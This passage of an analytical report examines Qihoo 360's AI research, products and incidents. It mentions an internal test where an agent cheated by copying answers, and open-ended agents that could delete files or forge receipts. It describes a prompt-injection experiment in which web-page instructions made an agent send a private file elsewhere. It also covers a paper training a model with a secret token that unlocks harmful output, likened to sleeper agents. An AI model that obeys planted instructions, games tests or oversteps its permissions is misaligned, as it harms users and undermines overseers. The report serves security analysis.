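Fixing the flaws that Tulongfeng finds in agent software makes agents harder to hijack but does little to prevent loss of control. Tulongfeng also has two of the features that Zhou cites to explain why AI has become so dangerous. It contains the experience of expert hackers, and 360 can run many copies of it continuously. 360 uses sealed environments to test the flaws Tulongfeng finds, and after the break-in at Hugging Face it needs to know that Tulongfeng could not escape those environments.

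## What 360 has published: model reports, software flaws and safety training

360's papers, technical reports and released models cover only part of what its engineers have worked on, because the company chooses what to publish.

### The Zhinao technical report

The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) explains how the 360Zhinao Team built its open 7-billion-parameter model. The team trained the model on 3.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). About 63% of the text came from web pages, and the rest included code, mathematics, books and patents.

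The team filtered the web pages by blocking sites known for pornography, violence or cheating, then used a list of sensitive keywords to remove more pages. It also labelled 60,000 examples by hand to train a program that recognises informative, coherent text free of pornography and violence. Finally, it replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with a marker. The team said this last step did little for the model's performance but was meant to protect internet users.

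The privacy filter gives some protection, since a model cannot reproduce a phone number that was never in its training data. But the filter detects only fixed patterns, so a person's name and street address could get through. Filtering out pages with forbidden words doesn't train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to indicate when it lacks an answer.

The team compared the finished model with 14 others of similar size on tests of knowledge, language, mathematics and programming. Its average of 56.15 put it third, behind ChatGLM3-6B and InternLM2-7B. It came first on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, with 74.11. It did worse on HumanEval, a programming test, where it solved 36% of the tasks and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B solved 53%. The team tested another version of Zhinao, which can read 360,000 tokens at once, by hiding a sentence in a long document and asking the model to find it.

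None of the tests measures safety or hallucination, and the team gives no figures for how often the model agrees to a dangerous request, falls for a trick prompt or invents a fact. The closest test is a set of questions about several supplied documents. The version that reads 32,000 tokens scored 48.06 on it, the best result in the comparison, but the score does not separate invented answers from misreadings of the documents.

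The later training relied heavily on human feedback. About 20 annotators wrote and compared answers, and 360 collected more than 1.5 million pairs of answers with the better one marked. It used these to train a reward model, which scores another model's practice answers. The clearest gains 360 reports from this work are in translation and the use of software tools. It does not mention teaching the model to refuse harmful requests.

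By then Zhou had been saying for about a year that connecting Zhinao to search would let it avoid hallucination, but the report includes no measurements to support that claim. The omission matters more for an open model than for 360's own services, because people who download Zhinao run it without 360's search engine or guardrails. 360 may have tested privately for forbidden content, since its public services had to comply with Chinese rules. But in the report, its engineers chose to tell other researchers about Zhinao's capabilities.

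### Vulnerabilities in the software around models

360's security researchers have studied the programs that run models. Their *大模型安全漏洞报告* ("Report on Large-Model Security Vulnerabilities") describes the nearly 40 flaws they found with help from 360's security large model. The report is undated, but all its official vulnerability numbers are from 2024.

The researchers had the security model map the code of open-source projects and assess the risks, then used its analysis to guide their own audit. They list 35 entries in 28 projects. Of these, 23 have a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. Fifteen would let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

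Many of the flaws are ordinary programming mistakes with serious consequences. AnythingLLM, a program for building chatbots on private documents, gave its owner's paid access keys to anyone who sent one simple request, because the request did not require a login. The llama.cpp component that splits a model's work among several machines did not properly check the data it received, so an attacker could combine several memory errors to take over the machines. Dify runs code written by users or models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to protect the rest of the system, and the researchers escaped from it with full administrator rights.

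360's researchers also explain why some flaws persist. Extra safety checks slow down training, and developers of training software compete on speed. Some developers also disagree about who is responsible. The makers of Ray, a program that distributes computing work, told critics that Ray is meant to run code remotely and that users must keep it on an isolated network. 360's researchers replied that many users don't, and that attackers have already exploited the weakness through web browsers. Both sides have a point, but a default that is safe only on an isolated network is a poor choice for software that many people install without an expert's help.

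The list is better evidence than a bare total, such as the 3,432 flaws that TechRadar says 360 later claimed for Tulongfeng, because readers can look up most of the entries. But the researchers do not say how many projects they searched, how many of the flaws the model flagged were false positives, or how much of the work people did. The list therefore shows the skill of the whole team rather than the quality of the security model.

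In February 2025 two members of the 360 AI Security Lab took part in a broader five-author study led by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the "supply chain" of language models, meaning all the software that developers use to build, run and connect them.

The researchers collected 4,157 vulnerability reports from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They removed duplicates, irrelevant projects and older reports, which left 597. Two researchers then labelled samples independently. Their agreement was only moderate in the first round (0.65, where 1 is perfect), so they clarified the rules and reached 0.91 in the second. The final sample contains 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024.

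| Part of the software | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, including chat interfaces and tools | 266 | 50.3% |
| Model training, operation and monitoring | 226 | 42.7% |
| Data storage and processing | 37 | 7.0% |

Poor control over files, memory and other resources was the most common cause, at 45.7%. In 130 cases, an attacker could manipulate a file path to reach restricted files. Another 25.1% came from software that used untrusted text without first making it safe. Developers had repaired 300 of the 529 flaws, but 8% of the repairs did not work, and 34 vulnerabilities came back.

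Only 28 of the vulnerabilities, about 5%, were directly linked to software that relied too much on a model's output. For example, an attacker could get a model to write a malicious database command that the surrounding program then ran. Most of the others could have occurred in software without a language model. The sample is biased, though, because two-thirds of the 597 reports came from huntr. People who hunt for rewards look where flaws are easy to find and someone will pay, so the table is a better guide to where they found flaws than to where the danger is greatest.

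Wang and colleagues argue that earlier research focused on harmful content and trick prompts and neglected the underlying software. This was a reasonable gap for a security company to fill, and it led 360's lab towards the part of AI *anquan* most like its older work.

### Agents that follow someone else's orders

A later report, *智能体安全实践报告* ("Agent Security Practice Report"), relates more closely to Zhou's warnings about agents. It describes more than 20 flaws that 360's vulnerability research institute and computer scientists at Tsinghua University found in open-source agent projects. Nineteen of the 21 entries have CVE numbers, all from 2025. Pan Jianfeng, 360's chief scientist, is among the seven contributors from the company.

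The researchers' most relevant experiment used Browser Use, a program that lets an agent visit websites and fill in forms. The program copied text from each web page directly into the model's prompt. The researchers took over the agent's task by putting instructions on a page. They could make the agent open a private file on the user's computer and submit its contents to another website. An attacker would not need to own the page, because a comment or an email could carry the same instructions.

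Zhou had warned in March 2025 that hackers could hijack agents in this way, and the experiment provides technical evidence for his warning. It does not show an agent losing control on its own. The researchers recommend sandboxes partly because a model can choose a harmful action without an attacker. They also suggest that future defences should detect agents that depart from their assigned goals, but they do not test such a defence or report how often agents depart from their goals without an attack.

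Their study of sandboxes would still help in that situation. They found that OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, started its sandbox with safe settings but then ran commands inside it with nearly unlimited privileges. A sandbox with that mistake offers less protection against any agent that tries to get out, whether or not a hacker is directing it.

### Training one model to behave in three ways

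The most detailed safety paper connected with 360 is about changing the model itself. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, taught a single model three ways of responding to risky questions and gave its operator a hidden switch between them. A version of the paper appeared in the AI alignment track of AAAI 2026, a large academic conference. The three modes are:

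- **Positive:** the model gives a lawful and useful answer, and steers the user away from harm.
- **Negative:** the model ignores safety rules. This mode is for a company's own testers, who need harmful text to test their defences.
- **Rejective:** the model politely refuses.

For example, if someone asks how to read a partner's private messages, the positive mode might explain why this is illegal and suggest ways to talk about trust, while the rejective mode would only decline.

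The training works as follows:

1. The researchers give a risky question and a written safety policy to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, which writes all three kinds of answer together.
2. They attach a random eight-character string to each answer's training example, with a different string for each mode.
3. They mix these examples with ordinary conversations and train Qwen3-8B on all of them.
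4. When the model is in use, the operator's server puts one of the strings in the system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see.

The safety examples came from 10,977 English questions and 16,521 Chinese ones, with three answers to each. The researchers used the standard loss function for training language models, a measure of error that the training tries to make as small as possible:

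L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x, b; θ)

Here *x* is the question, *b* is the chosen behaviour, *y* is the answer written for that behaviour, and θ is the model's parameters. *p* is the probability the model gives to *y*, and the sum covers all the training examples. A desired word adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Training changes the parameters to make the desired words more likely.

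The formula contains nothing new. The method works because each risky question appears with three different answers, so the model can predict the right one only by using the string.

Writing the three answers together also improved the safe ones. When the researchers trained a model only on positive answers that Qwen3-8B had written separately, it scored 77.55 on the English safety tests. A model trained only on positive answers written alongside the other two kinds scored 93.03. The full three-mode method scored 97.55, nearly matching the 97.58 of a more complicated two-stage training process. The method is useful for smaller developers because it makes safety training simpler and cheaper.

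The researchers also added strings for American and Chinese safety policies. They took the Chinese policy's risk categories from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which deals heavily with political content. A high safety score under the Chinese policy therefore partly measures compliance with the state's rules on speech. A company that offers the same model in several countries could switch policies without training a new model.

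### How well the model resists attack

The team built an evaluation model that gave each answer two points if it was safe and constructive, one if it was a refusal, and none if it was unsafe. The final score is the total divided by the maximum possible. For example, a model that gave 90 constructive answers, eight refusals and two unsafe answers would earn 188 of 200 points, or 94%.

This rule rewards models for helping people instead of refusing everything, but the score doesn't measure safety alone. A model that refuses every question scores 50%, the same as one that gives constructive answers half the time and dangerous answers the other half, though most operators would much prefer the model that refuses.

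The paper's main result is that attack prompts, which are designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, lowered the score of 360's model by 3.8% and the scores of six other models by an average of 21.5%. The figures below are averages of Si and colleagues' English and Chinese results on the same family of tests.

| Model | Ordinary risky questions | Attack prompts | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
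| 360's three-mode model, positive mode | 98.6 | 94.9 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 66.3 | 60.3 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 83.8 | 69.7 | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 70.9 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 97.9 | 72.7 | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 91.4 | 66.8 | 27.0% |
| Nemotron, 8 billion parameters | 77.1 | 56.0 | 27.4% |

360's small model did much better than Qwen3-8B and also beat the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. But the percentage decline alone can mislead. Llama's score was already low, possibly because the model refused many questions, so the score fell by only 9.1%.

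The team had a stake in the evaluation model's verdicts. It checked 2,540 of them by hand, found 97.5% correct, and did not use the evaluation model in training, so careless scoring is unlikely. But the checkers belonged to the team that decided what counts as a constructive answer.

Si and colleagues therefore added a second evaluation, in which three outside models, including one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, classified each answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. The results also indicated that the training had worked. The three-mode model answered safely 98.9% of the time when given ordinary risky questions and 92.5% of the time under attack. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 80.9% and 57.6%.

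360's team also compared the model with stronger rivals. The share of safe answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 97.0% to 92.2%, slightly less than the fall for 360's model. Across six sets of tests, the OpenAI model was marginally safer, scoring 97.6% against 97.4%, though 360's did better on a score that combines safety with helpfulness. So the team brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one, but the wide lead in its headline figure depends on which rivals it chose.

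Both evaluations used prepared sets of attack prompts, so the results are good evidence of resistance to familiar attacks but weaker evidence for new ones.

The researchers propose another measure, the Safety Alignment Margin, to show that the three behaviours are distinct inside the model. It uses the scores the model gives to every possible first word of its answer. For each answer, they calculate *a*, its average distance from answers of the same type, and *b*, its average distance from the nearest other type. They then divide (*b* − *a*) by the larger of *a* and *b*, and average the results across all answers. The measure runs from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning clearer separation.

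The three-mode model scored 0.131 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.033. A score of 0.131 is low on this scale, though Si and colleagues call the behaviours well separated. If every answer had that score, answers of the nearest other type would be only about 15% farther away than answers of the same type. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers measured their model in all three modes but Qwen3-8B only in its normal one. The attack tests are much better evidence that the method works.

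### The unsafe mode in the weights

An operator who runs the three-mode model also has a model trained to produce harmful text. In the English tests, the negative mode produced harmful text in about 68% of its answers. The positive mode did so in 0.6% of its answers on average and 3% under attack.

The researchers included the negative mode because companies use harmful examples to find weaknesses in their defences, and one switchable model is cheaper to maintain than separate safe and unsafe ones. They rely on secrecy, since users of an online service never see the strings that switch modes. A wrong string does not unlock the negative mode. With random strings, the model scored 90.83 on the English tests, below its usual 97.45 but well above Qwen3-8B's 78.29.

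Guessing an eight-character string is impractical, so a leak is the more realistic danger. 360's own vulnerability researchers list the system prompt among the sensitive information that a model may reveal. In normal service, such a leak would expose only the positive string. The negative string could still leak through an employee, a stolen configuration file or a server that switches modes by mistake. The paper tests the mechanism with random strings and with no string at all, so it does not show what would happen if a user typed the real negative string into a question.

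Si and colleagues compare their work with research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a hidden signal makes them harmful. They argue that their strings are different because the operator knows about them and can audit their use. The purpose is different, but the mechanism is much the same, since a short secret signal switches the model from safe to harmful. A customer who was not told about the switch could reasonably call it a backdoor. The researchers also say their work provides tools to detect and prevent sleeper agents, but none of their experiments finds or removes a hidden signal that the testers did not already know.

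Because of the risk, 360 kept the three-mode model private. It instead released TinyR1-S-8B, a version with the negative mode disabled and a new "adhere" mode for general use. Withholding the original has a small drawback, because other researchers cannot fully check it.

In positive mode, the outside judges rated 96.7% of the replacement's answers safe, but in adhere mode they rated only 62.4% safe, below the 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B, which 360's team started with. Si and colleagues acknowledge that adhere mode gives up safety for usefulness and is not meant for high-risk settings. But anyone who downloads the model can choose that mode, including for everyday work.

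### Qiyuan Tech, 360 and Alibaba

The four researchers give their employer as Qiyuan Tech in Beijing, not 360. But Lin Sun, one of the lead authors, has a contact address at 360.cn, and the code is in 360's GitHub account. Another author, Xiangzheng Zhang, also contributed to the Zhinao report. It is therefore reasonable to count the paper as 360's research, although these connections do not establish who legally owns Qiyuan Tech.

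Because the team used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the paper is evidence that people close to 360 know how to make a model safer, but it does not show that they trained Zhinao this way. Si and colleagues say their method avoids outside influence because Qwen3-8B writes its own training answers. Those answers still reflect choices Alibaba made when it trained the model, so 360 inherits some of Alibaba's judgement about what a good answer is.

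Using someone else's model makes sense partly because Qwen3-8B is public, so other researchers can repeat the experiment from the same starting point. 360 had also begun to build other models this way well before Zhou said in 2026 that it would not compete to make the largest ones.

360 seems to have used the technique beyond the paper. *TinyR1-32B*, a page by the model-hosting company Featherless AI, describes a larger 360 model that uses control strings to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier version focused on mathematics, programming and science. The control strings are the best sign in 360's published work that safety research affected a model the company later released.

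### The publications by subject

The other publications are mostly about model capability. 360ZhiNao's *Tiny-R1-32B-Preview* (2025) presents a reasoning model that nearly matched the full DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics. 360ZhiNao's *Light-R1-32B* (2025) introduces a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that scored 76.6 on a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 72.6 for a DeepSeek model of the same size. 360ZhiNao's *Light-R1-32B-DS* (2025) describes a variant that needed only 3,000 training examples. The team released Light-R1's data and code as well as the model, which helped other developers learn from it.

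In March 2025, researchers from Beihang University, the 360 AI Security Lab and two other universities tested DeepSeek's language, image-reading and image-making models for unsafe output (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*). Zhou was holding up DeepSeek as an example that same month, which suggests that the lab's researchers had some freedom to look for flaws in the models of a company he admired.

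The table sorts eight publications found in December 2026 through two searches of a public archive of research papers and four web searches. The search terms were the names of the company, its lab, Qiyuan Tech and individual researchers, not risks such as loss of control. The two Light-R1 models count as one publication because they share a paper. The table leaves out 360's white papers about its guardrails and evaluation services.

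| Subject | Publications | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Zhinao report (2024), Tiny-R1 (2025), Light-R1 (2025) | 3 |
| Software security | Report on nearly 40 vulnerabilities (undated, with 2024 CVE numbers), supply-chain study (February 2025), agent report (undated, with 2025 CVE numbers) | 3 |
| Content safety | DeepSeek evaluation (March 2025), switchable safety (2025) | 2 |
| Loss of control or dangerous capabilities | None | 0 |

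The last category would include tests of whether an agent resists being switched off, hides what it is doing or copies itself to another computer, and of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The agent report comes closest, with its study of sandboxes and its advice to watch for agents that depart from their goals. The switchable-safety paper is also related, since its model behaves very differently when given a secret signal. But the researchers chose that signal themselves and did not study a model that had developed hidden behaviour on its own.

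Including models and datasets released without a paper would shift the count further towards capability. The company uses the account name Qihoo 360 to share models for making images, trying on clothes and make-up virtually, following instructions, and searching text and pictures. The menu of 360's AI research site lists a browser agent, image editing and two kinds of search, but has no heading for safety.

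The software research matches Zhou's warnings well. In 2019 he wanted security firms to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and by 2024 his company was doing so. The content research followed his 2023 proposal to supervise models, though Chinese regulation gave 360 the same reason to do it. The publications match his concern about hallucination much less well. He ranked it first among the weaknesses of language models in 2023, but none of the eight publications is mainly about measuring or reducing it.

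All the dated publications came before loss of control became Zhou's main subject in the second half of 2026. He had spoken of a threat to humanity since February 2023, and nearly four years is long enough for a company with several research teams to publish at least a small experiment on the subject, though it would be unfair to expect a paper on the OpenAI incident of July 2026 by December.

The empty category is still weak evidence about what 360 does internally. A search by company name can miss a paper that lists only a university or an affiliate, as the Qiyuan Tech paper nearly did. Different search terms might find more work. Companies also keep some results private because publishing them would help competitors, embarrass the company or show attackers what to try.

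The eight publications don't include 360's test in which an agent copied its answers from another folder. In a short paper on the test, 360 could report which model the agent used, how often it cheated and whether 360's monitoring caught it. Other researchers could then try to repeat the result, and customers would have some evidence of whether 360's products can detect the behaviour its founder warns about.

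## How 360's own AI products behaved

Zhou's cheating agent came from an internal test. Other failures reached customers. A 360 children's watch gave a racist answer, and an agent program shipped with a secret key in its installer. In 2026 the company abandoned an agent design it could not make safe enough for office networks.

These cases are known because they drew attention or because Zhou chose to discuss them. Nobody outside 360 knows how many requests its products handled properly in the same period, so a few incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They can show what went wrong and whether 360 had taken the precautions Zhou recommends.

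### An insulting answer from a children's watch

In August 2024, a parent in Henan province posted a 360 smartwatch's answer to a child who had asked whether Chinese people are the smartest in the world. China Media Project dates the post to 21 August, while VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024) dates it to 22 August.

The answer began "The following is from 360 search". It described Chinese people as having small eyes, small noses and big faces, and said that some were clever but "the stupid ones are the stupidest in the world." It also questioned whether China invented the compass, gunpowder, papermaking and printing, saying that "history can be fabricated", and credited Westerners with inventing mobile phones, computers and motorways.

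RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”* reports that Zhou had been posting about the success of a Chinese video game, and that angry users filled his comment section with demands for an apology. One Weibo user asked whether 360 audited the outside data it used, and a blogger suspected infiltration from abroad. The story still spread less than perceived insults to China usually do. Posts about it drew barely four million views on Weibo, and China Media Project found many users surprised that it was not trending. RADII reports that 360's shares fell 3.69% the next day, though a fall of that size can have other causes.

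Zhou apologised and said the watch ran software from May 2022. He said its answers came from "grabbing public information on websites" rather than from AI in the strict sense. According to VOA, he said 360 had already removed the harmful content and was upgrading the software to an AI version. The company took the watch off sale until the update was ready. Zhou added that even the latest AI sometimes produces nonsense because of hallucination.

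China Media Project doubted the claim that the watch did not use AI, because 360's own online shop advertised it with "AI voice support". The claim and the advertisement could both be true, since a watch can use AI to recognise a child's speech and read out a search result. But the marketing also promised an AI chatbot, so parents had good reason to think AI was answering.

### Where the answer came from

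Three different faults could have produced the insult, and each needs its own remedy.

| Possible fault | What would have happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A language model composed the insult itself | Better training, or checking answers against documents |
| Bad source | The software copied a hostile web page | A short list of approved sources |
| Missing filter | Nothing stopped the text before the child received it | A check on every answer |

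The evidence suggests that the answer came from a bad source and that the filter was missing or ineffective. The answer cited 360's search engine as its source before anyone had complained, so Zhou did not invent that explanation afterwards. The phrase "I admit" in the passage about stupid people sounds like a forum comment. The software was also older than ChatGPT and Zhinao. Finding the original web page would show whether this explanation is right.

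A list of forbidden words would probably have missed this answer, because "small", "eyes" and "faces" are harmless words. A small model that classifies whole answers would have been more likely to catch it. Zhou had suggested such a filter a year earlier, yet a 360 product for children still had no effective check. The failure happened because the software was old, but that is a weak excuse, since 360 knew its age and could have updated or withdrawn it sooner.

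Zhou's remarks about hallucination confused the issue, because the insult came from search, and connecting a model to search is his usual remedy for hallucination. A modern model using the same search engine might have summarised the same page more politely, or recognised it as abusive and ignored it. The promised AI version could therefore have been an improvement, but it would have brought a new risk of invented answers. Deleting the reported answers was a weaker fix, because the next question could lead to another bad page. 360 could have limited the children's watch to answers from a children's encyclopedia and had it tell the child to ask an adult about everything else.

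OECD's *Chinese Children’s AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, names devices from Xiaomi and Little Genius as well as 360. It lists a denial of the Nanjing Massacre among the offensive answers and reports that the manufacturers blamed outside data or unofficial software.

### Zhinao in an outside hallucination test

The watch shows little about how often 360's language models invent things. *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, is more useful for that. It compares test results for 37 models, including 360 Zhinao 2-o1. The models also include GPT-5, so the tests took place in August 2025 or later.

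The researchers measured two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination conflicts with the real world. They tested for it by asking models to supply information, spot false facts and notice contradictory premises in a question. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instructions or the text they supplied. Higher scores are better, and the final score matches the average of the factual and faithfulness scores.

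| Model | Factual | Faithfulness | Final | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 | 86 | 1 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 57 | 88 | 73 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 | Joint 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 | Joint 20 |
| 360 Zhinao 2-o1 | 49 | 60 | 55 | Joint 25 |
| Spark 4.0 Ultra (iFLYTEK) | 19 | 64 | 41 | 37 |

Zhinao scored in the upper half of the list on facts, level with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3. Its weakness was faithfulness, where it tied with three other models and beat only Meta's Llama 3.3.

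Zhinao's faithfulness score casts doubt on Zhou's claim that search lets it avoid hallucination, because search helps only if the model sticks to the documents it receives, which is part of what the score measures. The score also falls when a model ignores a formatting request or leaves out something the user asked for, so it doesn't show how often Zhinao misreads a document. 360's search products may also do better on facts than the model alone. The result covers only one version, and HKU Business School gives no margins of error in its announcement, so a gap of a few points means little, but the 20-point gap between Zhinao and DeepSeek-V3 on faithfulness is harder to dismiss.

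### Security Lobster and the leaked key

OpenClaw, nicknamed the "lobster", is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. Fang (2026), in *China's OpenClaw craze*, compares it to an automated junior employee and reports that it reached 20 million monthly users in a month. Zhou welcomed it at a press meeting on "lobster safety" on 12 March 2026, saying it would quickly spread the idea of agents in China and move AI from answering questions to doing work, according to 新浪网's *周鸿祎:OpenClaw将推动智能体概念普及,中国AI进入“大模型智能体”阶段* (2026).

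360 released Security Lobster at about the same time (reported dates range from 10 to 14 March). It installs OpenClaw with one click. According to index.vn, Zhou promised that it would not harm users' systems, delete their data or leak their passwords and private information.

Within days, security researchers found one of 360's private keys in the installer. A server uses its private key to prove its identity when a program connects to it, so anyone who copied this one could pose as any server under myclaw.360.cn, the address that Security Lobster's online services used.

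Two technical checks confirm the leak. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) found that the key matched 360's public certificate. Feng (2026) repeated the comparison in *360 Shipped Its Wildcard TLS Private Key Inside a Public Installer* and got the same result. The certificate was valid until April 2027, but on 16 March a replacement with a new key appeared and the issuer revoked the original. Feng found that some servers that report revocations still listed the old one as good that evening.

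Neither check found evidence that anyone had used the key in an attack. An attacker would also have had to redirect a user's traffic to a fake server, for example by controlling a public Wi-Fi network. That server might then have captured the access keys that users pay for or sent a harmful update to a program with access to their files.

DomainTools considers a packaging mistake the most plausible cause of the leak, and an automatic scan for secrets before release should have caught it. Although the leak did not involve a failure of the AI itself, it undermines 360's sales pitch more than the watch does, because protecting keys is ordinary security work and 360 offers its security record as the reason to trust its AI. The quick replacement counts in the company's favour.

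360 kept expanding the product after the leak. In May it gave every employee 100 million tokens to use on Security Lobster, which by then contained more than a hundred specialised agents, 环球网 reported. The company also announced "Lobster Coach", a feature for training a personal agent in ten minutes. On 19 May its vulnerability researchers published *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), which describes how programs built on OpenClaw were changing from tools that wait for commands into more autonomous agents.

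### One expense claim, two kinds of agent

Five weeks later, Zhou said that 360 had left the lobster out of Nami Work. He based the decision on the difference between workflow agents, which follow steps people set in advance, and open-ended agents, which are given a goal and work out the steps themselves.

| | Workflow agent | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Fill in the claim form from the receipts in this folder" | "Get my travel costs refunded by Friday" |
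| Steps | The company sets them | The agent chooses them as it goes |
| Tools | A receipt reader and a spreadsheet | Anything it can open, install or get permission to use |
| If a receipt is missing | It stops and asks | It may search private email, contact the hotel or make up a receipt |
| Cost | Fairly predictable | Higher with every new attempt |

The open-ended agent is more useful when something unexpected happens, because it might get the missing receipt from the hotel, but the same freedom allows it to forge one. According to 钛媒体, Zhou compared such an agent to an employee who ignores the rules and has unlimited permissions. He said that an agent that changes with use may suit an individual, but that a company cannot accept software whose functions all change within a year without notice.

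He had ranked the two kinds of agent differently in August 2025. 环球网's *360周鸿祎使用自动驾驶分级解析AI Agent的五个级别* (2025) describes his scale, with workflow agents at level two, agents that plan for themselves at level three, and 360's own "swarms" of cooperating agents at level four. He presented the swarms, which could carry out tasks of 1,000 steps and use 5 million to 30 million tokens, as a breakthrough. Ten months later, he was warning companies about the costs and dangers of agents that work this freely.

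### Why 360 dropped the lobster

Zhou gave two reasons. Wallstreetcn reports that he cited the lobster's uncertain safety limits and the poor value of the tokens it consumed.

Zhou's safety argument came from 360's own experience. The company had spent half a year trying to stop open-ended agents from deleting files and damaging computers, and concluded that it could not predict what they would do, 钛媒体 reported. On 24 June Zhou told 新京报 that this unpredictability, which he attributed partly to the agents' ability to change themselves, was a security problem with no solution inside company networks (*周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos*, 2026). In March he had promised that Security Lobster would not delete data, but his June account shows that 360 could not guarantee this for the kind of agent the product installed.

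The cost argument is also strong. Zhou said that an open-ended agent can use dozens of times as many tokens as a workflow agent, or even more than a hundred times. By his figures, the lobster needed more than ten million tokens to check the weather and more than 100 million to make a slide presentation, which exceeds the allowance each 360 employee received in May.

An agent's cost and its risk of causing damage both grow with the number of actions it takes. In a hypothetical case where each action had an independent 0.1% chance of causing damage, a workflow agent that took 20 actions would have a 2% chance of causing damage, while an open-ended agent that took 1,000 would have a 63% chance. The longer run would also cost about 50 times as much if each action used the same number of tokens. A company that limited the number of actions to save money would therefore also make its agents safer.

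In May, 360 announced cheaper settings for Security Lobster, which makes it less likely that cost was the whole explanation. The company said one setting cut token use by up to 99% and another cut costs by about 80%. If they worked as advertised, 360 already had a partial answer to the cost problem by June, whereas Zhou said the safety problem had none. But the cheapest setting may have saved tokens by doing less, in which case a useful lobster would still have been expensive.

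It is also unclear how completely 360 gave up the lobster. On the day of Zhou's remarks, 证券时报's *三六零推新一代AI工作平台“纳米Work”* reported that Nami Work had "deeply optimised" the lobster, which suggests improvement rather than abandonment. 雷峰网's *发挥20年安全原生优势，360发布新一代企业智能体工作平台纳米Work* reported that before the launch in July, 360 tried OpenClaw and other agents on more than 1,000 tasks in its own business, collected 56,000 comments and produced 166 versions in five months. The lobster therefore seems to have been a prototype that 360 learned from, even if the finished platform uses a different design.

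This decision is better evidence that 360 takes agent risk seriously than any of Zhou's speeches, because the company gave up half a year's work on a popular kind of product. Headlines collected in DoNews' *openclaw* show its rivals launching such products, with Baidu releasing a lobster for businesses in March and Tencent following in April. But the sacrifice was limited, because 360 was selling a replacement a month later.

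Zhou had some doubts early on. In March he told a Beijing forum that general-purpose lobsters were still tools for enthusiasts and poorly suited to standardised business processes, 环球网 reported. But 360 kept promoting its own lobster until its engineers had struggled with it for months, and his strongest statements came after that. So the company's experience with the product probably shaped his warnings more than the reverse.

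### How tightly Nami Work controls its agents

Nami Work keeps more of the open-ended agent approach than Zhou's June remarks suggest. According to 雷峰网, its users only state a goal, and the platform chooses the AI experts, models and methods. A DoNews column reports that after finding risks in OpenClaw's permissions and actions, 360 borrowed from the design of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code also plan many of their own steps, and 360 mainly changed how much an agent can access.

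Zhou's remedy was to put the agent in a separate virtual machine or a cloud "office", where a mistake could not spread to the company's network, and to let it use only approved tools. In the expense example, the agent could still choose its own steps, but it could not open the employee's private email or install a program.

Commercial pressure has already affected part of this protection. The cloud office was a main selling point in July, but many individual users preferred to work on their own computers. 360 began charging for the cloud computer separately from membership on 2 September. Customers without it lose the separation between the agent and their own machine, although the limits on tools and files may still protect them.

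In October, 360 let users pass WeChat messages, files and saved items to Nami Work's agents. This is convenient for people who receive assignments by chat, but it also gives the agents text written by other people. 360's researchers had taken over an agent in another program by hiding instructions on a web page, and a WeChat message could carry similar instructions. 360 could show whether its controls stop such attacks by publishing test results for Nami Work.

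Nami Work has relatively few users, so public complaints are unlikely to reveal any serious weakness soon. DoNews cites figures from the research company Analysys that rank it 18th among Chinese desktop office agents in September, with 2.27 million visits, compared with 85.34 million for Tencent's WorkBuddy.

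## Spending, staff and safety commitments

Advertising brings in about half of 360's revenue and security about a sixth. The figures below for 2022 to 2024 come from 360 Security Technology's annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), which gives only totals for 2022. The 2025 research figure comes from Quartr's *360 Security Technology (601360) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and the 2026 totals come from the half-year results that 360 Security Technology (2026) published in August.

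| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and internet services | – | 4,521 | 4,166 | 4,394 | – |
| Games and paid memberships | – | 1,099 | 1,379 | 1,950 | – |
| Smart devices | – | 1,570 | 1,014 | 798 | – |
| Security and other | – | 1,765 | 1,287 | 1,446 | – |
| **Total revenue** | 9,521 | 9,055 | 7,948 | 8,693 | 4,172 |
| Research and development | – | 3,104 | 3,202 | 3,230 | – |
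| Net profit or loss | −2,204 | −492 | −1,094 | 263 | 216 |

The 2023 segment figures are calculated from the growth rates that 360 gave for 2024. The segments add up to slightly less than the totals because 360 also has some minor income.

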